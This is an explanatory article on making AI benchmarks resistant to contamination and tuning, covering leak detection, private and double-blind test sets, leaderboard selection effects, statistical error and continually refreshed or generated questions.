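# Designing AI benchmarks that resist tuning and contamination, and how their rankings compare

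## What a benchmark ranking measures and how training can distort it

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Every model gets the same tasks, and their average scores determine the ranking, which is often published on a public leaderboard. The method dates from the late 1950s. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt sums it up as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, letting developers do whatever they like with the training set, and ranking their models on the test set.

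People usually read a benchmark score as evidence of an ability broader than the tasks themselves. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates the phenomenon (the ability of interest) from the task that stands in for it and the metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Only about half of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered evidence of construct validity.

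Benchmarks of broad knowledge, of coding and of research reproduction turn tasks into scores in rather different ways. MMLU, the best-known test of broad knowledge, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on subjects from chemistry to philosophy, and a model's score is the share it gets right. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, has 500 problems from real open-source Python projects; the model reads a bug report and changes the code, and it passes only if the change satisfies tests it cannot see, some checking the fix and others checking that nothing else broke. CORE-Bench, a benchmark of research reproduction, supplies a published study's code and data, and the model has to rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results. (Reproduction in this sense reruns a study's own code and data. Replication is harder: it rebuilds the study from its written description.)

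Hardt's case for benchmarks rests more on rankings than on scores. In the 2010s, when image classifiers competed on a collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, a model's accuracy could change considerably between datasets, but the order of the models mostly stayed the same. Researchers built a deliberately noisy substitute from web data, retrained the main models on it from scratch, and got the same ranking. But those models had all learned from the same training set. Developers train language models on vast scrapes of the web and on data they often keep private, so outsiders usually cannot check how much of a test, or of something very like it, was in a model's training data.

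### Four causes of a misleading score

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a clear case. When an automated probe gave GPT-5.2 the ID of one problem and a fragment of its description, the model wrote out the original human fix, including the correct class and method and the exact condition the programmer had added. OpenAI compares this to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam. The problems come from public code that many developers train on, and Bean and colleagues expect contamination even when developers act in good faith.

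Training on the test task means training on material that resembles a benchmark's tasks without containing its actual questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) introduced the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and they do not regard the practice as misconduct. For example, the makers of the model StableLM 2 rewrote some of its training text to look more like question answering. This can raise a model's score on a question-answering benchmark even if the text contains none of the benchmark's questions. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who crammed and so beats a stronger one who did not. The effect may be large, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attribute to it most of the lead that newer models held over older ones on MMLU and GSM8K at equal compute.

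The line between contamination and training on the test task is blurry. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines training text that matches a test question in substance but shares none of its wording, such as a thorough paraphrase. A search for matching strings of words will miss it, and there is no obvious rule for deciding whether a paraphrase still counts as "the actual question".

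Developers can also adapt the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions so that it can act as an agent and work through a task in many steps. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how this adaptation gradually becomes specific to one benchmark. A developer runs an agent on a fixed benchmark, looks at what failed, adjusts the prompts, time limits or error-recovery routine, and runs it again. Each change may be sensible by itself, but some will help on that benchmark and little else.

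Even a developer who reports results honestly can distort a ranking by choosing the prompt that worked best. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. Contributors to that leaderboard may supply their own prompts. The ranking changed when the researchers gave one model its best prompt and left the others on their defaults.

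Scaffolds leave even more room for tuning. On CORE-Bench v1.1, a corrected version of the benchmark with 39 tasks, Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks in the Codex CLI scaffold and 51.3% in CORE-Agent. The score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, though the 44-point gap doesn't prove that anyone tuned either one. Nor is CORE-Agent simply a bad scaffold, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 tasks in it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites monitoring in which changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by 15. These shifts are larger than the gains of 2 to 4 points that papers often present as progress.

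Tuning to a benchmark is any adaptation that raises a benchmark score by more than it raises ability at the work the benchmark is meant to represent. Practice on similar problems or a better scaffold therefore counts as tuning only to the extent that the gain does not carry over to real work. The score alone does not show how much of the gain carries over.

Some benchmark tasks are themselves faulty. In SWE-bench Verified, the tests for one problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, look for a function named `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so a correct fix without a function of that name fails. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, also point to ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and bad grading. They estimate that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K are invalid. After correction, the model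 DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest in the ranking to second place, presumably because the models' scores were so close that a few bad questions decided the order. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding benchmark, are faulty.

Faulty tasks also make contamination worse. If a test requires something that the description leaves out, a model can pass only by guessing or remembering it. OpenAI found this in a problem from Django, a web framework, where the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Its solution passed, so the result partly measured memory.

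### How much of a difference is chance

A benchmark free of all these faults would still have a limited number of questions, and another batch of equally good questions would give somewhat different scores. The standard error is the typical size of that chance error. For questions marked simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. Suppose that two models take a test of 100 questions and score 60% and 55%. The standard errors are √(0.60 × 0.40/100) ≈ 0.049 and √(0.55 × 0.45/100) ≈ 0.050, or about 5 points each. To get the standard error of the difference, square the two errors, add them and take the root: √(0.049² + 0.050²) ≈ 0.070. So the models differ by 5 points, with a standard error of about 7. By the usual convention a difference counts as real once it exceeds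 1.96 standard errors, which here is nearly 14 points. It would take about 750 questions for a 5-point lead to qualify.

For the same two scores, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.6 points on MMLU, 3 points on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, and 11 points on the 39 tasks of CORE-Bench v1.1.

Models normally answer the same questions, and an analyst can exploit that. If both models tend to fail on the same hard questions, then part of the luck of the draw hits them equally and cancels out of the difference. Miller therefore recommends comparing the models question by question:

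SE of the paired difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' marks. With r = 0.5, the 7 points in the example fall to about 5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the paired comparison too, since it costs nothing. Even then the 5-point lead is only about one standard error, and if the models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of more than one standard error 32% of the time. Few benchmark papers make any such check: Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in 16% of those they reviewed.

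Adding questions reduces chance error but not the other distortions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured this for scaffolds, using results from 22 agent benchmarks. They computed a reliability figure between 0 and 1, where a value near 1 means a ranking would stay much the same under new conditions. The figure was at least 0.93 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but for the underlying models across scaffolds it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark. Adding infinitely many tasks of the same kind would have raised the models' figure by at most about 0.10, because most of the uncertainty came from testing so few scaffolds.

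Chance error also explains saturation, the state in which a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish the best models. CORE-Bench v1.1 is saturated, since the best agent solved every task and several others missed only one. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) also requires the top scores to be close to the highest level that models seem able to reach on the benchmark. If the best models are bunched together well below that level, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. Using an index that compares the spread of the top five scores with the standard error, the paper found saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks. On a valid benchmark, saturation can mean that models have mastered the task.

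### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's τ (tau) measures how far two rankings agree. Take every possible pair of models and check whether both rankings put the two in the same order. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree, then

τ = (C − D)/(C + D)

Suppose one benchmark ranks four models ABCD and another ranks them BACD. Of the six pairs of models, the benchmarks order five the same way and one, A and B, differently, so Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

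τ is easier to interpret as a share of pairs. If there are no ties, every pair either agrees or disagrees, so with N pairs, D = N − C. Then τ = (2C − N)/N, which rearranges to C/N = (1 + τ)/2. In the example, this share is 1.67/2 ≈ 0.83, or five pairs out of six. A τ of 0.5 means that three pairs in four agree, not half of them. Half the pairs agree when τ is 0, which is the average result for a random ordering.

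### Where the views part

Researchers disagree about whether secrecy prolongs a benchmark's usefulness. A private test set consists of questions or answers that the benchmark's makers withhold from the public and from model developers. Supporters argue that developers cannot train on questions they have never had. After auditing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said it would keep investing in privately written benchmarks. But Akhtar and colleagues found that private test sets had little effect on saturation, while benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer. Only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy has little effect. Secrecy is still likely to have limits, because it does not stop anyone from training on similar tasks and it makes errors in the answer key harder for outsiders to spot.

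The other dispute is about why benchmarks rank the same models differently. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) ran 61 open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) on 24 benchmarks. The average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means they ordered about one pair of models in four differently. Agreement was hardly higher among benchmarks on the same subject, with an average τ of 0.55 for mathematics. A common explanation is that models have different strengths, which would make the disagreement useful to someone choosing a model, who should then look at the benchmark closest to the job at hand. Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to unequal preparation instead. When they gave every model the same additional training for each benchmark before testing it, the average τ rose to 0.76, and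 two benchmarks then disagreed on about one pair in eight.

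## The case for keeping the questions secret

A model cannot memorise questions it was not trained on. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) argues for secrecy on this ground and, like OpenAI, compares contamination to a leaked exam. The organisers of a discussion session at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, go further. They want benchmarks that evaluators never publish and keep refreshing, which they argue makes contamination "impossible by design".

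In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues borrow another argument, about incentives, from economics. A developer who knows exactly what a benchmark rewards may find it easiest to work only on that, while one who doesn't know has to improve more broadly. In one economic model they cite, an employer announces two possible ways of weighting a worker's results and picks one at random, so a worker who dislikes risk puts effort into everything. This can beat the best fully transparent scheme if the worker also knows more than the employer about their own strengths. But if people respond to a known target by really improving, transparency may work better.

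### How to detect a leak

The most direct check is to cut each question into overlapping runs of, say, eight or thirteen words, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and search the training data for those runs. Short runs match by accident, and long ones miss lightly edited copies. *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) applied the method to its own system, in which language models write fresh questions, answer them and grade one another. It compared 400 of the new questions with 491 items from five public benchmarks and found no 13-word run in common. This rules out word-for-word copying from those items, though not paraphrase.

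Outsiders rarely have a model's training data, so they search the web for benchmark questions instead. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched for the opening of each of 513 MMLU questions. They flagged the 13.8% for which the top results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This shows how many questions are easy to find online, but not that any particular model trained on them.

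Benchmark makers can prepare for leaks by adding a canary string, a unique marker such as a long random code, to every file of the test. Developers can then filter out any document that contains the code. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, its training data must have included the code, which is too random to guess. BIG-bench, a large collaborative benchmark that Google researchers coordinated, includes a canary string. But OpenAI said in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into the training data, and it left the benchmark out of its results. Canary strings can miss leaks because someone who posts a test question on a forum is unlikely to include the code. A model may also have learned the code from a page that only discusses it.

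Researchers can also test a model's memory directly, as OpenAI did when it looked for memorised code fixes. Reddy and Karmakar hid one wrong answer in each multiple-choice question, told the model which answer was right, and asked it to write the missing one. Knowing chemistry isn't enough to reproduce an examiner's wording of a wrong answer, so an exact match suggests memorisation. The six models produced an exact match 14% of the time on average. Reddy and Karmakar also report that 72.5% of questions triggered some sign of memorisation, but that figure includes partial matches and a test in which models filled in a missing word of the question. A good reader can often guess a missing word from context, so the 72.5% figure probably overstates contamination by a lot.

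Another test is to reword the questions, since a model that relies on familiar wording should do worse when the wording changes. In the same study, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on paraphrased questions. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and did better on them than on the originals, and because DeepSeek-R1's score of 29% on the originals, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, suggests a fault in the set-up.

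Researchers can avoid some of these problems by writing new questions that closely match an existing benchmark and checking whether scores drop. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets should be Contamination-Resistant*, cite a 13% fall in accuracy for a Mistral model on an uncontaminated counterpart of GSM8K. Researchers can also compare scores on older and newer questions from the same source. Truong and colleagues recall that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and none of ten recent ones. Such a split is very unlikely to arise by chance, but the newer questions may be harder.

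Apartsin and Aperstein dealt with this difficulty in a small experiment by measuring the gap before and after a deliberate leak. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open-weight model, to memorise 200 public questions from SciQ, a science benchmark, and compared its scores on those questions with its scores on 100 fresh ones testing the same ability.

| Model | 200 public questions | 100 fresh questions | Gap |
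|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 62.5% | 53% | about 10 points |
| Small model after training | 100% | 74% | 26 points |
| GPT-4o mini, for comparison | 84.5% | 81% | 3.5 points |

The clean model already had a gap of 10 points, perhaps because the public questions were easier. Subtracting it from 26 leaves 16 points of memorisation. That was enough to put a tiny model above GPT-4o mini on the public questions, and the fresh questions restored the order. (With so few questions, the 16 points have a standard error of up to about 7.5.)

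Fresh questions removed only part of the gain from training. The small model's score rose by 37.5 points on the public set and by 21 points, from 53% to 74%, on questions it had never seen. Some of that 21-point gain may be a real improvement in science and some may be practice at this style of question, and both would raise its score on a secret test.

None of these methods needs to be applied to one benchmark in isolation. If scores on two related benchmarks normally rise together, a leak of one should push its scores above what the other predicts. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried this on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and the newer AIME 2025. They fitted the equation

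logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × L

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), a transformation that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and L is 1 for models released after the AIME questions came out and 0 for earlier ones. If γ is positive, later models do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. Across 90 models γ was positive, but with a p-value of 0.15, meaning that chance alone would produce a shift at least that large about 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore found no clear sign of inflation, though they could not rule out a modest amount. A clear shift would have been ambiguous anyway, since extra practice on similar problems could cause it as easily as a leak.

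### Forms of secrecy

The mildest form of secrecy is to publish a sample of the questions and hide the rest. Outsiders can see what kind of questions the benchmark contains, and the evaluator can compare each model's scores on the two parts, much as in the SciQ experiment. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, uses a similar method. Competitors get feedback on one part of the test while they work, and the final ranking is based on their scores on a hidden part.

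Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluation services, runs the tests for its SEAL leaderboards itself, using unpublished questions that experts write and review. It excludes models whose developers may already have seen the prompts. The company describes its methods publicly, but outside researchers cannot rerun the tests or examine the models' mistakes.

An evaluator can download an open-weight model and run a private leaderboard's questions on it directly. A proprietary model normally stays on its developer's servers, so the evaluator has to send each question there in readable form. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot that avoids exposing the questions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts that Google could not see, and they did not see the model's weights (its trained parameters).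 AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that MLCommons, a benchmarking consortium, had never shown to any model. Both tests concerned harmful content, not general ability.

The pilot used a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt whatever it holds in memory. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe roughly this procedure:

1. One party starts the enclave on a cloud server. The chip computes a fingerprint of all the software running there and signs it with a key that depends on secrets built into the chip.
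2. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature, and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Where a side wants to keep part of its code hidden, the enclave can check that the hidden part only calls functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
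5. Once both have approved, the code runs, the agreed results come out, and the enclave shuts down.

The cryptographic evidence proves that a genuine chip is running software with a particular fingerprint, but someone still has to read that software to determine whether it keeps the questions safe. In the pilot this was only partly possible, because Gemini relied on some proprietary code that AVERI could not inspect. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system from source to confirm that the published code produced the fingerprint.

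An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude, so the evaluator still has to trust them. Here Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services also signed and verified the evidence, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge requires more trust in the company. The arrangement seems better at preventing accidental leaks than at stopping a deliberate attempt by Google to get the questions. However, accidents are a large part of the worry, and a contract cannot prevent all of them.

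The pilot demonstrates a procedure, and Trask and colleagues give no scores. It is still a considerable advance on a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used software from the non-profit OpenMined to test GPT-2, an old public model, on public questions. OpenMined describes that trial in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. An earlier enclave design, from *Attestable Audits* (2025), adds a signed record that ties a published result to a particular model and test, which is useful for readers of a leaderboard. The record cannot show that the questions were good or that the developer hadn't trained on similar material.

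### Objections to secrecy

Outsiders can't check secret questions. Researchers have found many faulty tasks in public benchmarks, so private ones probably have some too. Truong and colleagues reply that benchmark makers can hide the questions and answers but publish what the test is meant to measure, how they score it, and their evidence that the scores mean what they should. The College Board does this with the SAT, the American college admissions test. It keeps live questions confidential but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. This answers only part of the objection, because a validation study may reveal that a test as a whole measures the wrong thing, but it won't reveal that the answer to a particular question is wrong. An independent auditor has to see the questions to find that kind of error.

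The organization that holds the secret questions may also have a stake in the rankings. Scale AI, for example, sells training data to developers whose models it ranks. Truong and colleagues worry that this data may share patterns with Scale's tests, which would give its customers an advantage even if no questions leaked.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is the best-known case of an AI developer having access to a benchmark's secret questions. The research group Epoch AI built it and presented it as unpublished, but didn't disclose that OpenAI had funded it until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on it. Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them, and that Epoch AI was withholding about 50 problems from OpenAI as a check. Many of the mathematicians who wrote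 problems had not known of OpenAI's role. OpenAI's competitors had no such access, and readers who compared the scores didn't know that, though this does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems. Prompt disclosure would have told readers about the unequal access, and withholding some questions from the funder partly corrects for it.

When an evaluator sends questions to a developer's server, the developer can keep an exact copy of every one. The double-blind pilot tries to prevent this. The evaluator keeps the answer key, but the developer could pay experts to write another. Isaac and colleagues say that contracts and promises not to log prompts have long kept such questions confidential. That may well be true, but an evaluator can't easily verify it. In its face recognition tests, the US standards agency NIST avoids the problem by having companies submit their software and running it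 on data that NIST keeps. Leading AI developers are reluctant to hand over their models like this. An evaluator can also retire questions after use, which limits the damage from any leak but makes the benchmark expensive to maintain.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose instead to publish the test in a form that models can answer but cannot learn from. A developer needs a question's text to train on it in the ordinary way, because the model learns by predicting each word from the ones before it. But a model can answer a question using only the internal state it reaches after reading it. The benchmark's makers would therefore run each question through a widely used model and publish that state as cached numbers, along with the correct answers in plain text. They estimate that MMLU in this form would take up about 3.7 gigabytes after compression.

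The scheme works only if nobody can practically turn the numbers back into text, a model answers from them about as well as from the question itself, and other models can use them after translation. All three conditions are uncertain. Models have different internal states, so each new one needs its own translation. Researchers have already recovered text from such caches in some kinds of model. Adding noise makes this harder, but too much would presumably spoil the answers. If a model can answer a question from its cached state, an attacker could perhaps use a simpler method and ask it to repeat the question. Multi-step tasks, such as those for agents, would need a different version of the scheme.

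### Tuning to a test nobody can see

A developer can tune to a hidden test without learning a single question, as long as it can submit repeatedly and see the scores. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, all of which would get 60% of an endless supply of questions right. On a test of 100 questions each score has a standard error of 4.9 points. If the errors are independent, the luckiest of 20 will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the best version should score around

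60 + 1.87 × 4.9 ≈ 69%

The developer publishes only the 69% score. The nine extra points are entirely luck and would disappear on a new set of questions.

Real versions of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, which makes the effect smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best of 20 should score about 66%. A longer test also reduces the effect. With 1,000 questions and independent errors, the best of 20 should score about 63%.

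In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described how an attacker can use score feedback to beat chance on a hidden test with yes-or-no answers, without ever reading the questions. The attacker submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score above half, and combines them by majority vote. To prevent this, Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that reports a new score only when it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin, so that most submissions reveal almost nothing about the hidden answers.

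The same year, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, including Hardt, published a more general method called the reusable hold-out. It compares a result on the training data with the result on the hidden data. If the two roughly agree, the researcher gets only the training result. If they don't, the researcher gets the hidden result with random noise added. Either way, each query reveals little about the hidden data, so the same data can be used for many more rounds. The method is harder to apply to language models, because their developers don't usually share a training set with the evaluator.

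Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows how selection can work on a major leaderboard. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Since visitors keep bringing new prompts, no developer can memorise the test in advance. But Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies were testing many versions privately and publishing only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. (Several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

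How much this helped is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect and give inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions are assumed to vary, and put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the votes, and one with an 11-point lead wins about 52%.

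Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the gap was ordinary noise because the margins of error overlapped. This is correct, but a developer exploits such noise by picking the best score. Arena's stronger defence is that when versions really do differ, testing them helps a developer find the best one. In that case, only the lucky part of its score is misleading.

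Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for instance to three versions at a time, but Arena did neither. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, still allows developers to test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. But Arena now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. This is a sensible way to correct for lucky scores, because the new votes played no part in choosing which version to release. Arena has also kept a public list of retired models since June 2025, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*.

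Another change requires a developer that wants a score at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 that differed from the public one and was customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

Fresh votes do not correct for tuning to the voters' tastes, and Arena still shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that a language model judges the answers on ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

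## The case for replacing the questions continually

A question written today cannot be in the training data of a model that finished training last month. If new questions keep arriving, a benchmark's makers can publish them all with answers. Outsiders can then look for faulty questions and study the models' mistakes, which a private test set doesn't allow. The new questions can come from people who wrote them for another purpose, or from software that generates them on demand.

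### Questions newer than the training data

Programming contests publish new, dated problems every week. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain et al., 2024) collects them from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. If a model's training data ends in October 2023, an evaluator scores it only on problems from November 2023 onwards. The evaluator runs each program the model writes against hidden tests.

The dates of problems matter because models may have memorised older ones. The base version of DeepSeek Coder 33B, an early open-weight coding model, solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September 2023. GPT-4o's scores fell starting with problems from November 2023, its official cutoff. If the contests had become harder, both models' scores should have dropped in the same month, so memorisation is the likelier explanation. Scores on problems from the other sites changed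 fairly smoothly over time.

Still, later contests can be harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) accounts for this with control models whose training data ends after the last problem in the set. These models could have seen every problem, so if they also do worse on the later ones, those are probably harder. The paper then tests whether another model's score drops by more than the controls' scores at that model's own training cutoff. For DeepSeek-V3-0324, the estimated extra drop was 5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.3 to 11.5. The estimate was larger for April and May 2024, when there should have been no extra drop, than for the model's actual cutoff in July, and the paper does not count the result as a detection.

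The absence of a drop also proves little. *Test of Time* (2025) used o4-mini to rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o showed a clear drop on the originals but not on the rewritten versions. Scores on model-written questions may therefore stay smooth over time even if the tested models have seen the underlying problems.

All this assumes the evaluator knows when a model's training data ends. As systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) points out, a published cutoff may cover only one stage of training, with later stages using newer data, and some developers don't give a precise date. It is safer to go by the release date, since a model can't have trained on anything written after its release. But under this rule, a new model has no clean questions on the day it comes out.

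The cloud company Nebius runs SWE-rebench, which uses models' release dates to flag possible contamination. Its software continually gathers bug reports from open-source Python projects, and the code changes that fixed them, and turns them into tasks like those of SWE-bench. The leaderboard marks in red any result that includes tasks older than the model's release. By that rule, GPT-5.4's result for February 2026 is possibly contaminated, because the tested version dates from 5 March. According to SWE-rebench's method page, every model uses the same simple scaffold and attempts the whole set five times.

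Dates don't close every leak, because the fix is usually on GitHub by the time anyone tests a model. An agent with web access could look it up. The team therefore switches off web search in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. It could not do this for a third, Junie, and instead checked by hand that Junie had not relied on searches beyond the task's own GitHub repository. (That is a weaker safeguard, since the repository is where the fix ends up.)

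SWE-rebench (2026) had 57 tasks in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, just ahead of GPT-5.2 with 64.4%. The leaderboard lists a standard error of 0.66 points for the top score, but that covers only the variation between runs on the same tasks. Chance variation in which bugs were available that month adds a standard error of up to 6.3 points, so these results can't reliably separate first place from twentieth (58.0%). The team has since moved to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports 110 new tasks for March to May, and Harbor's *SWE-rebench leaderboard* lists 860 in total.

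Collecting tasks automatically also lets some bad ones through. SWE-rebench's team admits that some tasks may be poorly described or unsolvable, so scores may be lower than on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks people checked by hand. In February, for some tasks, the team began giving models the names of functions that the tests call, which addresses the kind of fault OpenAI found in the pylint problem.

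A benchmark that relies on the dates of its questions also stops working when its makers stop adding new ones. LiveCodeBench's sixth release, still the latest in July 2026, has 1,055 problems, and the newest are from April 2025. Most current models have presumably trained on later data, so it has no problems that are sure to be new to them. The benchmark is also saturated, with Claude Fable 5.1 leading at 90.5% and the top ten models within 3 points of one another in the testing company Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), last updated in September. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models, but *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, still tests on recent problems from the sixth release.

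### Questions generated on demand

BeyondBench doesn't depend on anyone writing new questions. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, describe generators for 44 types of task, from arithmetic on lists of numbers to Sudoku, with 117 variations among the medium and hard types. One of the hard types is the N-queens puzzle, in which the model must place n queens on an n × n chessboard so that none attacks another. Here is how the program would produce and mark a small one:

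1. It picks the settings at random, keeping the puzzle small enough for a full answer to fit within the model's output limit. Suppose it picks a 4 × 4 board with one queen already fixed in row 1, column 2.
2. A solver finds every valid arrangement. On an empty 4 × 4 board there are two, with the queens in columns 2, 4, 1, 3 or 3, 1, 4, 2, reading from the top row down. The fixed queen rules out the second.
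3. If there is no solution, the program discards the puzzle. If there are several, it accepts any of them.
4. It sends the puzzle to the model, extracts the arrangement from the reply, and marks it correct if it is on the solver's list.

The solver replaces the human answer key, which removes a common source of faulty questions. But because of the first step, a model with a short output limit may get easier puzzles than its competitors, which would make their scores not quite comparable.

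Srivastava and colleagues argue that memorisation is negligible because there are so many possible puzzles. If a generator can produce P different instances and the training data contains C of them, the chance that a random new instance is in the training data is at most C/P. They take C to be below 10¹² and P to be above 10¹⁵, which gives a chance below 0.001. However, they elsewhere claim only more than 10¹² instances for N-queens and one other puzzle type, and with P = 10¹² the bound is 1, which doesn't limit the chance at all. The practical risk is still small, since training data is unlikely to contain a trillion N-queens puzzles.

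A more realistic problem is that Srivastava and colleagues used the same random seed, 42, in all their experiments. This lets others reproduce the results, but because the code is public, anyone with the same settings can also generate the questions in advance. An evaluator could avoid this by choosing a new seed once the models are final and publishing it with the scores.

A new seed doesn't stop a developer from training on millions of other generated Sudoku puzzles. Srivastava and colleagues reply that learning a general strategy from similar problems is genuine learning, and that this is what they want to measure. That is a good answer if the score is meant to show how well a model solves Sudoku. But if people read it as a measure of general reasoning, the extra practice may amount to tuning.

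Generators make it easy to raise the difficulty as models improve. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and eight need 255. Most open-weight models in the study did well with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. GPT-5, which could use tools, had the highest overall score on the hard tasks, at 71.7%.

Srivastava and colleagues also conclude that older benchmarks overestimate models' reasoning, because models that scored over 90% on GSM8K scored only about 50% on generated tasks. The gap is weak evidence of memorisation, since grade-school word problems and N-queens puzzles are different kinds of task, and the puzzles may be harder.

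### Questions that models write from textbooks

Puzzle generators are hard to write for subjects like corporate finance. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAME, a system in which language models write multiple-choice questions from textbook chapters. One model works out a chain of reasoning steps using ideas from the chapter, then writes a question whose solution follows that chain. A second model checks the steps and the answer. The 1,854 questions in machine learning and finance cost $515 to produce, so the researchers could afford to replace the set if it leaked. Experts checked 202 randomly chosen questions and found three wrong answers.

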